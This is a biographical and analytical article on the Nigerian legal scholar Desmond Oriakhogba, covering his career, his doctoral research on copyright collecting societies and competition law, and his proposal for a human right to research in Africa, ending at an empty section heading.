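# Desmond Oriakhogba: career and work in intellectual property law

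## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Desmond Osaretin Oriakhogba is a Nigerian lawyer and legal scholar who works on intellectual property, the law that gives people exclusive rights over creations such as songs, books and inventions. He is an associate professor in the private law department of the University of the Western Cape in Bellville, near Cape Town, South Africa. He became known for his work on collective management organisations (CMOs), also called collecting societies, which license the works of many copyright owners, collect the fees and share them out. He later studied access to knowledge and, from 2021, whether an AI system can be an inventor and AI regulation in Africa.

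Copyright is the exclusive right of authors, composers and other creators to copy, perform, adapt and distribute their works for a limited period. With a patent, a state grants an exclusive right over an invention for a limited period in return for a public description of how it works. A copyright exception lets people use a protected work without the owner's permission for purposes such as research.

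### From Benin City to Cape Town

Oriakhogba took his first two degrees at the University of Benin in Benin City, southern Nigeria. The University of Venda, where he later worked, and the publisher of his book *The Right to Research in Africa* (2023) both date his LLB, the basic law degree, to 2007 and his LLM, a master's degree, to 2014. For the LLM he combined coursework with a short dissertation, "Legal mechanism for enforcement and regulation of copyright in Nigeria: a comparative analysis". Regulation was later the theme of his doctorate.

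He also qualified for the Nigerian bar. Open AIR (Open African Innovation Research), a network that links scholars in Africa and Canada, introduces him as a Barrister and Solicitor of the Supreme Court of Nigeria, a title held by every lawyer on the country's roll.

By 2015 he was teaching in his old faculty, the Faculty of Law at Benin, and he signed *Authorship, Ownership and Enforcement of Copyright* (2015) as a lecturer there. The fifteen-page article on copyright in Nigeria appeared in the *South African Intellectual Property Law Journal*, which is edited by academics at the University of Cape Town. He later went to Cape Town himself. He also wrote outside intellectual property in these years. In 2016 he and Alero Fenemigho, another Benin law lecturer, published a review of Nigeria's National Youth Service Corps statute, according to the University of Pretoria's *Alero Fenemigho* page.

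He was a lecturer at Benin in 2015, but the post's start and end dates are uncertain because his later employers' profiles omit it. He was a research assistant in Cape Town's Department of Commercial Law from 2016, according to the *Editors* page of the South African Intellectual Property Law Journal. He may have resigned from Benin then or taken leave.

He wrote his doctoral thesis in the same department, under Caroline Ncube and Tobias Schonwetter. In *Strengthening the regulation regimes for collecting societies in South Africa and Nigeria* (2018), he asked whether the two countries should apply competition law (the law against restrictive agreements, abuse of market dominance and harmful mergers) to CMOs. The law faculty gave him a doctoral scholarship for 2017 and 2018. He also credits the university's postgraduate funding office, the faculty's intellectual property unit and a donor,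 George U. Timinimi, with substantial support.

In his acknowledgements, Oriakhogba thanks people at the institutions he was studying for literature and discussion. They include Mayo Ayilaran and Louis Udoh of the Musical Copyright Society Nigeria, a collective management organisation (CMO), and John Asein and several others at the Nigerian Copyright Commission, which regulates CMOs there. He describes the research as a desk and library study, so he treated these conversations as background rather than interview data.

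Sources date Oriakhogba's doctorate to either 2018 or 2019, and both are right. He signed the thesis on 22 July 2018, and the university's library record lists 2018 as its date of issue. The library received the file on 10 May 2019, and Venda and his publisher both date the degree itself to 2019. The gap seems to reflect ordinary examination and revision, since he thanks the external examiners in the deposited text for comments that improved it.

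### Ottawa, Venda and the University of the Western Cape

Oriakhogba became a Queen Elizabeth Scholar in July 2018, the month he signed his thesis. He entered the Canadian programme through Open AIR and held the scholarship until April 2019. As a scholar, he was a visiting researcher at the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society in 2018, and his project concerned a group of women beadworkers in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. That August he spoke at a legal pluralism conference in Ottawa about how intellectual property and gender equality relate to bronze casting in Benin City.

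He returned to Cape Town as a postdoctoral fellow in the Department of Public Law, and during the fellowship he also worked as a research assistant to Ncube's research chair in the Department of Commercial Law. His writing fits both roles, since besides his copyright work he wrote two book chapters on human rights with D. M. Chirwa, one about access to the internet and the other about regional protection of economic, social and cultural rights. The South African Intellectual Property Law Journal dates the fellowship to 2019–2020, while the University of Venda dates it from May 2019 to March 2021. Venda's dates are the better ones to use because they include months and come from a dated list of awards. From March to November 2020 he also held a research grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre, again through Open AIR.

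His next post was a senior lectureship in the Department of Mercantile and Private Law at Venda, in the far north of South Africa. He was there by early 2022 and probably started soon after the fellowship ended. Venda's selected list of his publications includes three books and five journal articles from 2021, among them the monograph that grew out of his thesis topic and his first two articles on AI inventors. In June and July of that year he also won two awards for work on the right to research, a proposed human right to carry out research that copyright law would have to respect. The Arcadia Foundation, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, funded both. One award came through the University of South Carolina and the library organisation eIFL, and the other through a network of academics that American University's law school in Washington convenes.

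He had moved to the University of the Western Cape by April 2023. On 17 April, he spoke about South African protection of indigenous cultural property in a webinar on 3D replicas and data ownership. The university's *CLIA member speaks on protection of indigenous cultural property* describes him as a senior lecturer and a member of the faculty's Centre for Legal Integration in Africa at the time. The university also lists two books he published that year: *The Right to Research in Africa* and the second edition of a textbook on Nigerian intellectual property law.

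He was still a senior lecturer in December 2023. He was most likely promoted to associate professor in 2024 or 2025, because he already has the higher rank in the publisher's biography for *Intellectual Property Rights and Sustainable Development Goals in Africa*, which he edited with Charlene Musiza and Sand Mba-Kalu. Afronomicslaw's *Book Review II* dates the book to 2025. The biography also lists him as Adjunct Professor at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, Kenya. The University of the Western Cape's *Desmond Oriakhogba* page omits this post, and the date he took it up is unclear.

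There is no sign of a change of post in 2026. Gotora (2026) wrote in *Book Launch Report* that Cape Town's intellectual property team saw the edited volume launched that February. In April the website Afronomicslaw ran a symposium of reviews of the book. Oriakhogba, Musiza and Mba-Kalu (2026) opened it with *Book Review Symposium Introduction*, where they wrote that they had drawn the book partly from talks at the All Africa Intellectual Property Summit in Kigali. Oriakhogba co-wrote two of the book's nineteen chapters, the introduction and a study of patents and public health in South Africa.

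### Work for WIPO, the journal and Open AIR

Oriakhogba is an independent consultant to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The University of the Western Cape and Open AIR's *Desmond Oriakhogba* page both describe this work as tutoring people who take distance-learning courses at the WIPO Academy, the organisation's training arm. His publisher adds that he is head tutor of the advanced course on intellectual property and traditional knowledge, the know-how that communities hold and pass down.

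His contact with WIPO goes back at least to June 2019, when he attended a two-week colloquium in Geneva for teachers of intellectual property, run by WIPO and the World Trade Organization. He presented a paper on South African collecting societies, which the organisers published in the colloquium's papers. Open AIR also records that he attended the 38th session of WIPO's standing committee on copyright, where member states discuss new international rules. Attending is not the same as negotiating for a government, but it is useful exposure for a scholar of copyright exceptions.

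He was an editorial assistant at the *South African Intellectual Property Law Journal* from 2017 to 2021, then became an associate editor for a term running from 2022 to 2025. His current university still lists him as associate editor. Juta has published the journal since 2013, and it has been on the South African higher education department's list of accredited journals since 2017, according to the University of Cape Town's *2020 Issue of the South African Intellectual Property Journal published* (2021). The editorial team is small, with Ncube and her Cape Town colleague Lee-Ann Tong as editors and, often, the postdoctoral fellow and researcher who work with them as assistants.

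One of his two 2021 articles on AI inventors appeared in the journal during his last year as an editorial assistant there. Editorial assistants do not necessarily help choose articles, and the journal is an obvious place to publish on the topic in South Africa. However, of his two articles in the journal, only the 2015 one appeared when he had no role there.

Open AIR has been the most constant of the three connections. Through it, Oriakhogba received the Queen Elizabeth scholarship and the 2020 grant. He is now listed as an alumnus of its group for new and emerging researchers and still works with the network as an expert collaborator. The scholarship scheme is a kind of apprenticeship that gives visiting scholars a good deal of independence. According to the University of Ottawa's page *Agelebe, Dennis Oghenerobor*, a more recent scholar leads his own project at the Ottawa centre while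 working with two of the network's co-leaders, Chidi Oguamanam and Jeremy de Beer. Oguamanam wrote the foreword to Oriakhogba's 2025 volume. Because he is a senior colleague in the same network, his praise for the book carries less weight than a stranger's would.

### The people he works with

Caroline Ncube matters most to his career. She holds the research chair in intellectual property, innovation and development at Cape Town, which is part of a state programme of university chairs. She also co-leads Open AIR and is an editor of the journal. She supervised his doctorate, and he worked for her chair during his fellowship. In 2020 he, Ncube and B. E. Reid published an article on copyright provisions that give people with disabilities access to works. In his thesis, Oriakhogba calls Ncube and Schonwetter his "teachers, mentors, and academic parents" and credits them with finding him funding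 and academic exposure.

Tobias Schonwetter was an associate professor at Cape Town when he supervised the thesis. He later edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* with Oriakhogba, Ncube and Isaac Rutenberg, which Venda listed as forthcoming from LexisNexis in 2022.

Chijioke Okorie's early career closely resembled Oriakhogba's. Like him, she took her doctorate in Cape Town, became a Queen Elizabeth Scholar with Open AIR and held a postdoctoral fellowship there. Her fellowship, which began in 2019, was the first under Ncube's chair. An earlier version of the South African Intellectual Property Law Journal's *Editorial Board* page lists both as editorial assistants, and both became associate editors in 2022. Okorie moved to the University of Pretoria as a lecturer and writes on African matters for The IPKat, an intellectual property blog.

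She and Oriakhogba have written together about the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), whose agreement has a protocol on intellectual property. Their first joint article, in 2021, dealt with licensing digital copyright across its member states. Their second, *Negotiating the intellectual property protocol* (Adewopo, Oriakhogba and Okorie, 2022), is a reworked version of a position paper that the three had submitted in March 2021 at the request of the Nigerian Office for Trade Negotiations. That request is the clearest case of a government body asking for his advice. Adebambo Adewopo, the senior co-author, was at the Nigerian Institute of Advanced Legal Studies when Oriakhogba thanked him in his thesis.

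Okorie also reviewed Oriakhogba's monograph on collecting societies for Afronomicslaw in March 2022 (Okorie 2022, *Book Review*). She knows the field well, but she was not an independent judge of the book because she had already been his co-author and fellow editorial assistant.

Oriakhogba's work with Ifeoluwa Olubiyi has been on Nigerian law. The thesis gives her affiliation as Afe Babalola University (ABUAD), in south-western Nigeria, and in it Oriakhogba thanks her and Okorie for help with literature and ideas. She and Oriakhogba wrote the textbook *Intellectual Property Law in Nigeria*, published in 2021 and revised in 2023, and a 2021 article on the Nigerian Broadcasting Code's implications for competition and for copyright in broadcasts.

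Oriakhogba's ties to Strathmore University are looser. He thanked Strathmore's Victor Nzomo in 2018, and Melissa Omino later interviewed him about his 2023 book for *The Right to Research in Africa*, an episode of The Friendly Troll, the podcast of the university's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law. Charlene Musiza, co-editor of the 2025 volume, is an older acquaintance who was already part of Cape Town's intellectual property unit while he was writing his doctorate. She is now a postdoctoral fellow there.

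## Doctoral research on copyright collecting societies

In his doctoral thesis, Oriakhogba concluded that Nigeria does not need competition law for collecting societies because its copyright rules already deal with the main abuses, but that South Africa does because its rules leave gaps.

### From the songwriter to the radio station and back

Collective management organisations (CMOs) exist because a radio station cannot find and bargain with every rights holder, and a songwriter cannot listen to every station for unlicensed use. A South African station might play several thousand songs a year, and a composer, a lyricist, a publisher, a performer and a record producer may all have rights in a single song.

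A songwriter first gives a collective management organisation (CMO) a mandate, which is authority to manage some of her rights. She can transfer the rights outright or license them and remain their owner. The CMO also signs agreements with its counterparts abroad so that each can license the other's songs in its own country. Its repertoire, the works it can license, can therefore cover much of the world's music.

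The station then buys a blanket licence, which lets it play anything in the repertoire as often as it likes for a fixed period. It pays one fee, so extra plays cost nothing. But it may have to pay for far more music than it wants.

The station needs licences from at least two CMOs. The Southern African Music Rights Organisation (SAMRO) licenses broadcasts of compositions. The South African Music Performance Rights Association (SAMPRA) handles "needletime", the right of performers and record producers to payment when someone broadcasts their recording or plays it in public. A smaller CMO does the same for independent performers and producers.

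The fee comes from a tariff, a scale of charges for one type of user. CMOs usually negotiate it with a trade association, and for radio it is often a share of the station's revenue. When SAMPRA and the National Association of Broadcasters could not agree, the dispute went to the Copyright Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which decided it in 2014. As Oriakhogba reports, the two sides and the two courts arrived at very different figures. For a station with revenue of R10 million a year, they would mean:

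| Who proposed or set the rate | Most the station would pay for needletime |
|---|---|
| SAMPRA | 10%, or R1 million |
| Broadcasters' association | a little over 1%, or just over R100,000 |
| Copyright Tribunal | 7%, or R700,000 |
| Supreme Court of Appeal | 3%, or R300,000 |

The appeal court reasoned that needletime should cost less than the right to broadcast the composition, for which SAMRO charged 3.25%. It also considered rates abroad, including India's 1% to 2%.

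Finally, the CMO divides the money, using the station's reports of what it has played, or a sample of broadcasts, to work out each recording's share. If the station pays SAMPRA R300,000, SAMPRA may keep up to R60,000 for its costs and must distribute at least R240,000. A recording that accounts for one play in a thousand would earn about R240. The performer and the producer would get R120 each unless they have agreed on a different split.

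### Natural monopolies and three harms

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve at lower cost than several could. It usually arises where starting up is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, as with water supply. Collecting societies partly fit this pattern. They need contracts, databases and staff to monitor broadcasts, but adding one more song costs them little.

Oriakhogba argues that a second CMO would not necessarily lower prices. If each CMO represents different hits, a station needs both licences, so neither CMO has to cut its price. His example is the United States, where three CMOs license performances of different songs and show little sign of competing for broadcasters.

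But the American history also weakens his argument. By his own account, two of the three CMOs started because the oldest, ASCAP, excluded some songwriters and charged too much, so new entrants did give people an alternative. He also uses "natural monopoly" loosely. He defines it as a market in which only one firm can survive competition, then says that several CMOs can coexist in one. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that each CMO has a monopoly over the songs it represents.

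The legal scholar Ariel Katz made the best-known objection to the natural monopoly argument. He accepts that individual licensing is costly, but says this explains only why musicians use middlemen, not why they should all use the same one. He also expects digital technology to make licensing cheaper. Some economists would let CMOs turn musicians away, so that rival CMOs could form around those they rejected.

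Oriakhogba replies, following the competition lawyer Josef Drexl, that CMOs free to choose their members would pick those with proven hits. Less popular musicians would lose bargaining power and pay more of the running costs. Stations would have to deal with several specialised monopolies. He would therefore keep the monopoly but require it to admit every eligible musician on equal terms and forbid it to demand exclusive rights. His case is stronger for radio and small rights owners than for the internet, where he accepts that large companies such as EMI and Sony have withdrawn their rights from CMOs and manage them directly.

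A monopoly of this kind can do harm in three ways, according to Oriakhogba:

- **Limits on owners' rights.** A CMO may insist on taking all of a songwriter's rights, including those she could license herself, or make it hard for her to leave.
- **Discrimination over membership.** It may refuse to admit her or treat her worse than other members. If there is no other CMO, she has no practical way to collect money from radio stations.
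- **Excessive or discriminatory fees.** It may charge the station too much, or more than it charges a similar station.

Copyright law and competition law deal with these harms differently. A copyright regulator usually sets rules in advance on membership, tariffs and payments, while a competition authority defines a market, asks whether a firm dominates it, and then looks for abuse. Oriakhogba sees the two bodies of law as complementary because both ultimately encourage creative work.

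Courts have not treated collective management organisations (CMOs) as illegal simply because they bring competing songwriters together to set a price. In *BMI v CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a blanket licence is a different product from the individual songs in it, and declined to treat it as automatically illegal price-fixing. Oriakhogba therefore asks how to control CMOs rather than whether to allow them. In his view, competition law should apply if the copyright regulator lacks the legal power to deal with their anti-competitive conduct.

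### Nigeria: one regulator for every CMO

The Copyright Act that Oriakhogba studied made it an offence to operate as a CMO without approval from the Nigerian Copyright Commission (NCC). An applicant had to be a company limited by guarantee, a non-profit form, and its main business had to be licensing works and collecting and distributing royalties. It also had to represent a substantial number of copyright owners, and regulations of 2007 required a list of at least 100 current or prospective members. The first approval lasted three years, and renewals lasted two.

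The NCC could approve only one CMO for each class of copyright owner, unless it found that the existing one did not protect those owners adequately. This discretion caused years of conflict in the music industry. The NCC first refused to approve the Musical Copyright Society Nigeria (MCSN), then approved it in 2005, and later withheld approval again. In 2010 it approved a new body, the Copyright Society of Nigeria (COSON), as the only music CMO. In 2017 the justice minister ordered the NCC to approve MCSN as well.

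The 2007 regulations directly addressed all three harms. A collective management organisation (CMO) had to admit every owner in its class and could not demand to be a songwriter's only agent. Songwriters could leave after giving reasonable notice. The CMO also had to offer its whole repertoire to users on non-discriminatory terms and could charge similar users different rates only if their circumstances justified it.

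CMOs had to agree tariffs with groups of users and notify the NCC. If talks failed, the NCC could send the dispute to a panel, and either side could still go to the Federal High Court. Payments to members had to reflect actual use as closely as possible. A CMO could normally keep no more than 30% of its royalties for costs. It had to hold money for seven years for owners it could not identify or trace. The NCC could suspend or revoke the approval of a CMO that broke the rules.

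### South Africa: strict rules for needletime only

South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission (CIPC) has comparable powers over needletime CMOs but much weaker powers over other CMOs. This is because when Parliament restored the needletime right in 2002, it let the trade minister make regulations only for the CMOs that would manage that right. The Copyright Act of 1965 had left out the right, by one account after lobbying by the state broadcaster.

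Those regulations, issued in 2006, allow the CIPC to accredit a CMO that acts for at least 50 performers or 50 producers. Accreditation lasts five years. The CMO must be open to everyone in the class it represents, offer its whole repertoire on non-discriminatory terms, and distribute at least 80% of its royalties under a plan that the CIPC has approved. The CIPC can accredit a second CMO if this will not undermine the first.

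None of this applies to SAMRO, which Baloyi (2022), in *Collective Management of Copyright in South Africa*, calls the largest CMO in Africa, or to the CMOs for books, films or the copying of musical compositions. These CMOs need no accreditation, and there is no limit on their number. Copyright law does not clearly require them to admit every eligible owner, cap their costs, or submit their distribution plans for approval. Company law fills some of the gaps, for example by barring non-profit CMOs from discriminating unfairly between members on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin.

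The authorities accredited the South African Recording Rights Association Limited (SARRAL) for needletime in 2007, although it already faced a court application to wind it up. In 2009 a court wound it up after finding mismanagement and a lack of transparency. The accreditation had failed to protect SARRAL's members, partly because officials did not check its finances properly and partly because the needletime regulations did not cover its main business, which was collecting royalties for copies of songs.

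### Does the conclusion hold?

Oriakhogba's conclusion follows from his test, but the two countries differ less than it suggests. In South Africa, a radio station can already challenge the tariff of any collective management organisation (CMO) before the Copyright Tribunal, which can also order a CMO to grant a licence that it has unreasonably refused.

The tribunal and the appeal court have also cut fees considerably. In a second case, SAMPRA asked the clothing retailer Foschini for R500 a year for every 50 square metres of shop space where customers could hear its music. Oriakhogba reports that Foschini proposed R279.46 and that the Supreme Court of Appeal set the fee at R150. The argument for competition law in South Africa is therefore stronger for songwriters, because one whom SAMRO turned away would have no comparable route to the tribunal, which mainly hears disputes about licences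 and royalty rates.

It is also unclear how South African courts would apply competition law to CMOs. In the Foschini case, the appeal court declined to consider competition arguments because nobody had raised them before the tribunal. Competition law applied to CMOs in principle, but no authority had used it against them.

Oriakhogba himself points out a gap in his conclusion about Nigeria. The 2007 regulations did not expressly forbid two CMOs from acting together to raise tariffs, and he doubted that copyright rules were the best way to deal with this. The risk became more realistic once the NCC had approved both COSON and MCSN. Competition authorities routinely deal with such agreements, so Nigeria seems to need competition law at least for this purpose.

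His test also looks at what a regulator may do, and he deliberately did not study how well CMOs obeyed the rules. In the COSON dispute, the NCC clearly had real powers but struggled to make COSON obey. Some of those involved in COSON accused it of unclear payments and of keeping more than 30% for costs. Its board removed the chairman in December 2017, but a general meeting reinstated him less than two weeks later. The NCC told COSON not to carry out the meeting's decision. COSON did not comply, and the NCC suspended its approval in 2018.

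Court rulings then made the NCC's position less certain. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that an unapproved CMO could sue for infringement in some cases if it owned the rights or held an exclusive licence. Oriakhogba reads this as covering mainly rights that a CMO acquired before May 1999, when the restriction on such lawsuits took effect. But Okorie notes that COSON has relied on the rulings to argue that it can keep operating without a licence. If COSON is right, the approval system that Oriakhogba's conclusion about Nigeria depends on is much weaker than it looks.

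Nigeria's first general competition statute became law in early 2019, while Oriakhogba was revising his thesis. It applies to CMOs in principle, so his view that Nigeria does not need competition law for them is a policy judgment. Nigeria also replaced its copyright statute with the Copyright Act 2022, which took effect in March 2023, so his findings on individual sections of the statute describe the earlier law.

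South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill could remove much of the reason for using competition law. The 2018 draft that he examined would require every CMO to apply for accreditation, let owners withdraw their rights, and allow the CIPC to take over a badly run CMO. He welcomed the wider coverage but found several faults. The draft had no maximum for running costs and no provision for a CMO that failed to get accreditation. It also dropped an earlier limit of one CMO for each right, which broadcasters had opposed.

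The bill had still not become law in October 2024, when President Cyril Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court. The gap Oriakhogba identified will remain until the bill or something like it takes effect. Under his test, competition law would then have a smaller role in South Africa too.

### The 2021 book and its reviewers

Oriakhogba developed the thesis into *Copyright, Collective Management Organisations and Competition in Africa*, which Juta published in 2021. The book's main addition is Kenya, which had appeared only briefly in the thesis. He wanted the book to inform policy across the continent. In *Introduction to Book Symposium* (2022), he wrote that more than 32 African countries had at least one CMO and that together these CMOs collected about €64 million in 2020.

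Oriakhogba argues that Kenya offers a way to resolve Nigeria's conflict over music. Kenya's copyright board has approved three music collective management organisations (CMOs), one for songwriters and publishers, one for record producers and one for performers. The three issue joint invoices under a common tariff. In his thesis, Oriakhogba had already recommended a similar arrangement for Nigeria, with a single place where users could buy a licence covering all three repertoires. Adebambo Adewopo, later his co-author, had argued that separate CMOs would cause confusion and waste resources.

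Okorie describes the Kenyan model as a way to promote healthy competition among CMOs. This is doubtful, because each of the three CMOs would have a monopoly over a different set of rights. The more likely benefit is simplicity, since a radio station would get one bill and each group of owners would run its own CMO. In his introduction to the symposium, Oriakhogba acknowledged that intervention in all three countries, including Kenya, had often led to conflict between regulators and CMOs.

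The reviews in the 2022 Afronomicslaw symposium were mostly favourable. Okorie praised the book's history of Nigerian CMOs and thought its discussion of cases would help practising lawyers. Baloyi, a former senior manager and lawyer at SAMRO, called it the first book to examine competition law and CMOs in Africa in depth, and agreed with its account of South African law. However, Oriakhogba had thanked Baloyi in the thesis and relied heavily on his work, so Baloyi's agreement is not wholly independent. Outside the symposium, Forere's *Book Notice* discussed the book over four pages of the *South African Law Journal*.

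Inniss (2022) made the main criticism in *Review of Oriakhobga's Copyright, Collective Management Organizations and Competition in Africa*. Inniss accepted that competition law has some relevance to CMOs but doubted that its rules suit them in every respect, and thought that contract and copyright law fit them better. However, Inniss does not name a competition rule that would work badly, and American and European courts have adapted competition rules to CMOs for decades. The two also disagree less than it seems, because Oriakhogba would leave CMOs to copyright regulators that have adequate powers.

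Inniss also found too little in the book about settling disputes through arbitration, mediation or conciliation, but accepted that this was not its focus. The Nigerian cases in the thesis support this criticism. COSON ended its tariff dispute with the country's broadcasters by agreement in 2014, and it later settled a lawsuit against the telephone company MTN before trial. In both cases, the parties negotiated a tariff without a ruling from a copyright regulator or a competition authority.

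## Research access, traditional crafts and African trade

Oriakhogba's work on collecting societies dealt mainly with how copyright owners collect and share their money. He then turned to people who need copyright works but cannot get them. *The Right to Research in Africa*, a 106-page book published by Springer in July 2023, developed a working paper from August 2022. In the book, Oriakhogba argues that African countries should recognise a human right to research with the same standing as copyright.

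### Why copyright exceptions fall short

Oriakhogba defines research broadly, to include both organised scholarship and the everyday inquiries people make just to find something out. In a 2024 condensed version of the book for the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, he writes that Africa produces less than 1% of the world's scientific output. He accepts that low funding, poor infrastructure and a shortage of researchers contribute to this, but gives more weight to barriers to accessing published literature.

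He cites only one study there for this ranking, on South African schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that useful materials were behind paywalls and that pupils lacked materials in their home languages. Copyright explains part of this, since translators need permission, but a lack of money for translation could have the same effect.

Most copyright laws already have some exceptions for research. A common type is fair dealing, which permits fair use of a work for purposes listed in the statute. Oriakhogba uses a WIPO study to show how patchy these exceptions are among the African Union's 55 member states:

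| Type of copyright exception | Member states |
|---|---|
| Research, under a general exception such as fair dealing | 25 |
| Preservation of works | 26 |
| No exception for libraries at all | 13 |
| Loans between libraries | 1 |
| Delivery of documents to users | 1 |
| Exchange of copies across borders | 0 |

An exception is also only a defence, so a researcher can rely on it if a copyright owner sues her but cannot use it to demand access to a paywalled article. Oriakhogba doubts that African parliaments will fix this by themselves. He argues that colonial powers brought copyright to the continent without considering its researchers, and that richer countries still threaten trade sanctions or aid cuts when African governments try to rebalance their copyright laws. His example is South Africa's attempt at copyright reform.

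### Building the right from existing ones

He builds the new right from four existing ones: the rights to science and culture, freedom of expression, education and property. Ekhator (2024) explains in *Book Review Symposium* that Oriakhogba finds them in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two United Nations covenants that turned most of it into binding law, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. He then looks for them in the constitutions of 25 African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa.

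The right to science covers access to scientific knowledge and researchers' freedom to choose their methods. The right to culture supports access to libraries and museums, and freedom of expression includes a right to obtain information. The right to education also supports access to learning materials. The right to property and the authors' rights that accompany the right to science protect the people who wrote the material.

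Sindane (2024) observes in *Book Review Symposium* that Southern African constitutions usually treat science as part of freedom of expression and place firmer duties on governments to provide education. West African constitutions tend to protect property in stronger terms. Oriakhogba's method could therefore give researchers a better claim in Southern Africa than in West Africa, where copyright owners could rely on the property clause.

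In its final form, the right lets researchers get access to information, decide the course of their own research, and benefit from what they write, including by being paid when others use it commercially. Oriakhogba counts indigenous and traditional communities as authors because outsiders increasingly want their knowledge for research.

### What copyright law would have to allow

Under his proposal, people doing non-commercial research could use copyright works for free, whether the owner is a private company or a public body. Commercial researchers might have to pay. If an owner refused permission or set unreasonable terms, researchers could enforce their right of access.

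Oriakhogba distinguishes commercial from non-commercial research by its purpose, who benefits, what the benefits are and whether the public can use the results. A linguist who publishes her findings openly would pay nothing for the novels she analyses, while a company that uses the same novels to develop a product for sale could owe their authors a fee. He admits that the distinction is blurry, because a non-commercial project can become commercial and companies can use openly published results.

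The South Centre article leaves open who would set the fee or decide whether an owner's terms were unreasonable. South Africa's Copyright Tribunal, which already hears disputes over CMO licences, would be an obvious candidate.

Governments would have to repeal laws that unjustifiably restrict researchers' access and avoid enacting narrow or inflexible exceptions. In treaty negotiations, they would have to press for open exceptions and refuse commitments that reduce access. Beyond copyright, they would have to provide the public with well-stocked libraries, archives and internet infrastructure, especially for people with disabilities and those in rural areas.

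In a video talk summarised by infojustice, Oriakhogba suggested that such a right would let users access information without relying on the state. This is hard to reconcile with the long list of state duties. The claim is more plausible if he means that users could go to court without waiting for parliament to write an exception for them.

### Is a new human right necessary?

One objection is that the right to research does not exist in law. Okorie notes in *Realising a 'Right' to Research in Nigeria and South Africa* (2023) that neither country's constitution, nor any human rights instrument, explicitly recognises it. She uses the phrase for what copyright law allows researchers to do, but acknowledges that Oriakhogba sees a basis for a fundamental right.

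Oriakhogba accepts that the right is unwritten. In his introduction to Afronomicslaw's symposium on the book in June and July 2024, he wrote that the right is implicit in the rights to science and culture, at least for scientific research. He still wants an explicit right because, he argues, those rights barely address everyday inquiry and are too broad to match the specific protection that copyright has. He also argues that attempts to strike a balance within copyright law have failed.

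This is a reasonable answer to the objection, since courts often derive specific rights from general ones, but it is less persuasive as a case for a new right. In *Blind SA* (2022), a case Oriakhogba cites, South Africa's Constitutional Court held the Copyright Act unconstitutional because it required blind people to get copyright owners' permission to convert books into formats they could read. The court relied only on rights already in the constitution. But the ruling required a lawsuit and helped one group, so an explicit right could still spare other users from bringing similar cases one at a time.

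There is also a political problem, because governments that have not widened their copyright exceptions have little reason to adopt a stronger right that would force them to. Okorie proposes an easier route, in which ministers and agencies publish how they interpret existing research exceptions. This could help researchers sooner, although officials cannot make a narrow exception broad by interpreting it.

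In his review, Ekhator called the book innovative and found its conclusion convincing, but noted that people in several African countries cannot ordinarily enforce socio-economic rights in court. Although he did not pursue the point, it is a serious one for Oriakhogba because the rights to education, science and culture are all socio-economic. In those countries, the new right would rest mainly on freedom of expression.

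Sindane was more critical. He drew on the legal scholar Andreas Rahmatian to argue that African constitutions resemble one another because they follow European and American models that colonialism left behind. He was therefore suspicious of this uniformity, though he conceded that Oriakhogba may be correct that it supports the new right. A rule's colonial origin does not show that it would fail researchers today. Still, Oriakhogba blames colonial history for the faults of African copyright law, and Sindane has reason to ask why the same criticism should not apply to human rights law.

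### Text and data mining

Text and data mining is computer analysis of large collections of text or data, which usually involves copying them. AI developers train models on such collections, and copyright owners can object to the copying even if no person reads the copies. *Generative AI and copyright* (2026), a note by the South African law firm Werksmans, treats the use of African works for training as an unsettled legal question.

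Oriakhogba does not mention text and data mining in the South Centre article or in his introduction to the symposium. The closest he comes is a passing reference to "an era of emerging technology research". Sean Flynn and Dick Kawooya, who helped lead the international project that supported his work on the right to research, addressed mining in their advice on Nigeria's copyright bill. They backed a broad research exception and suggested adding a specific one for mining. They recommended Singapore's exception as a model because it covers both commercial and non-commercial uses, and publishers cannot remove it by contract.

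Oriakhogba's general scheme would give AI companies less favourable terms. A university could mine newspapers without paying if it shared the results openly, but a company training a commercial model might owe the publishers a fee. The unclear line between these uses would matter a lot, since a university could assemble a collection of African-language texts for free and a company could later train a product on it.

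### Beadworkers, disability and cross-border trade

Oriakhogba went to Ottawa for a project on people who get little from intellectual property law. He studied women beadworkers in Woza Moya, a project of the Hillcrest AIDS Centre Trust in KwaZulu-Natal, through qualitative research and a literature review. He published the results in 2020 as an Open AIR working paper and as *Empowering rural women crafters in KwaZulu-Natal*, an article in the *South African Law Journal*. The journal lists him as both a lecturer at Benin and a Cape Town fellow, which suggests that he had taken leave from Benin rather than resigned.

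Zulu beadwork is a traditional cultural expression, an art form that a community hands down over generations. Copyright protects new works by identifiable authors for a limited time, so it suits beadwork poorly. In his 2020 working paper *Working around the Gender Gap in Intellectual Property Regimes*, Oriakhogba studied one beadwork project and found that the women in it seemed to gain considerable power over their lives and work despite this poor fit. He attributed this to open collaboration and to social entrepreneurship, meaning business run for a social purpose. But because he studied only one project, it is difficult to separate the effect of sharing ideas from that of belonging to an organised charity scheme.

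The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 requires member states to allow accessible copies of books for people who are blind or have other difficulties reading print. A country that did only this might do nothing for a deaf student who needs captions on a film. *Beyond the Marrakesh VIP Treaty* (Ncube, Reid and Oriakhogba, 2020) looks at a wider group, including people with hearing, cognitive and physical disabilities. It identifies the technologies each group uses and examines how copyright affects them.

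Oriakhogba's two articles about the AfCFTA appeared before its members adopted their intellectual property protocol in 2023. Copyright is national, so a music streaming service operating across Africa may need separate permission for the same song in each country. In their article on digital licensing, which the University of Venda lists in the *European Intellectual Property Review*, Oriakhogba and Okorie considered guiding principles for licences covering several countries.

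The second article was about what Nigeria should seek from the protocol. Adewopo, Oriakhogba and Okorie recommended taking guidance from an existing African model law on the rights of local communities, farmers and plant breeders. The law also regulates access to biological resources, such as plants that companies want to use in medicines or seeds. Their advice fits Oriakhogba's later view that communities should benefit from research on their knowledge.

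### The Nigerian textbook

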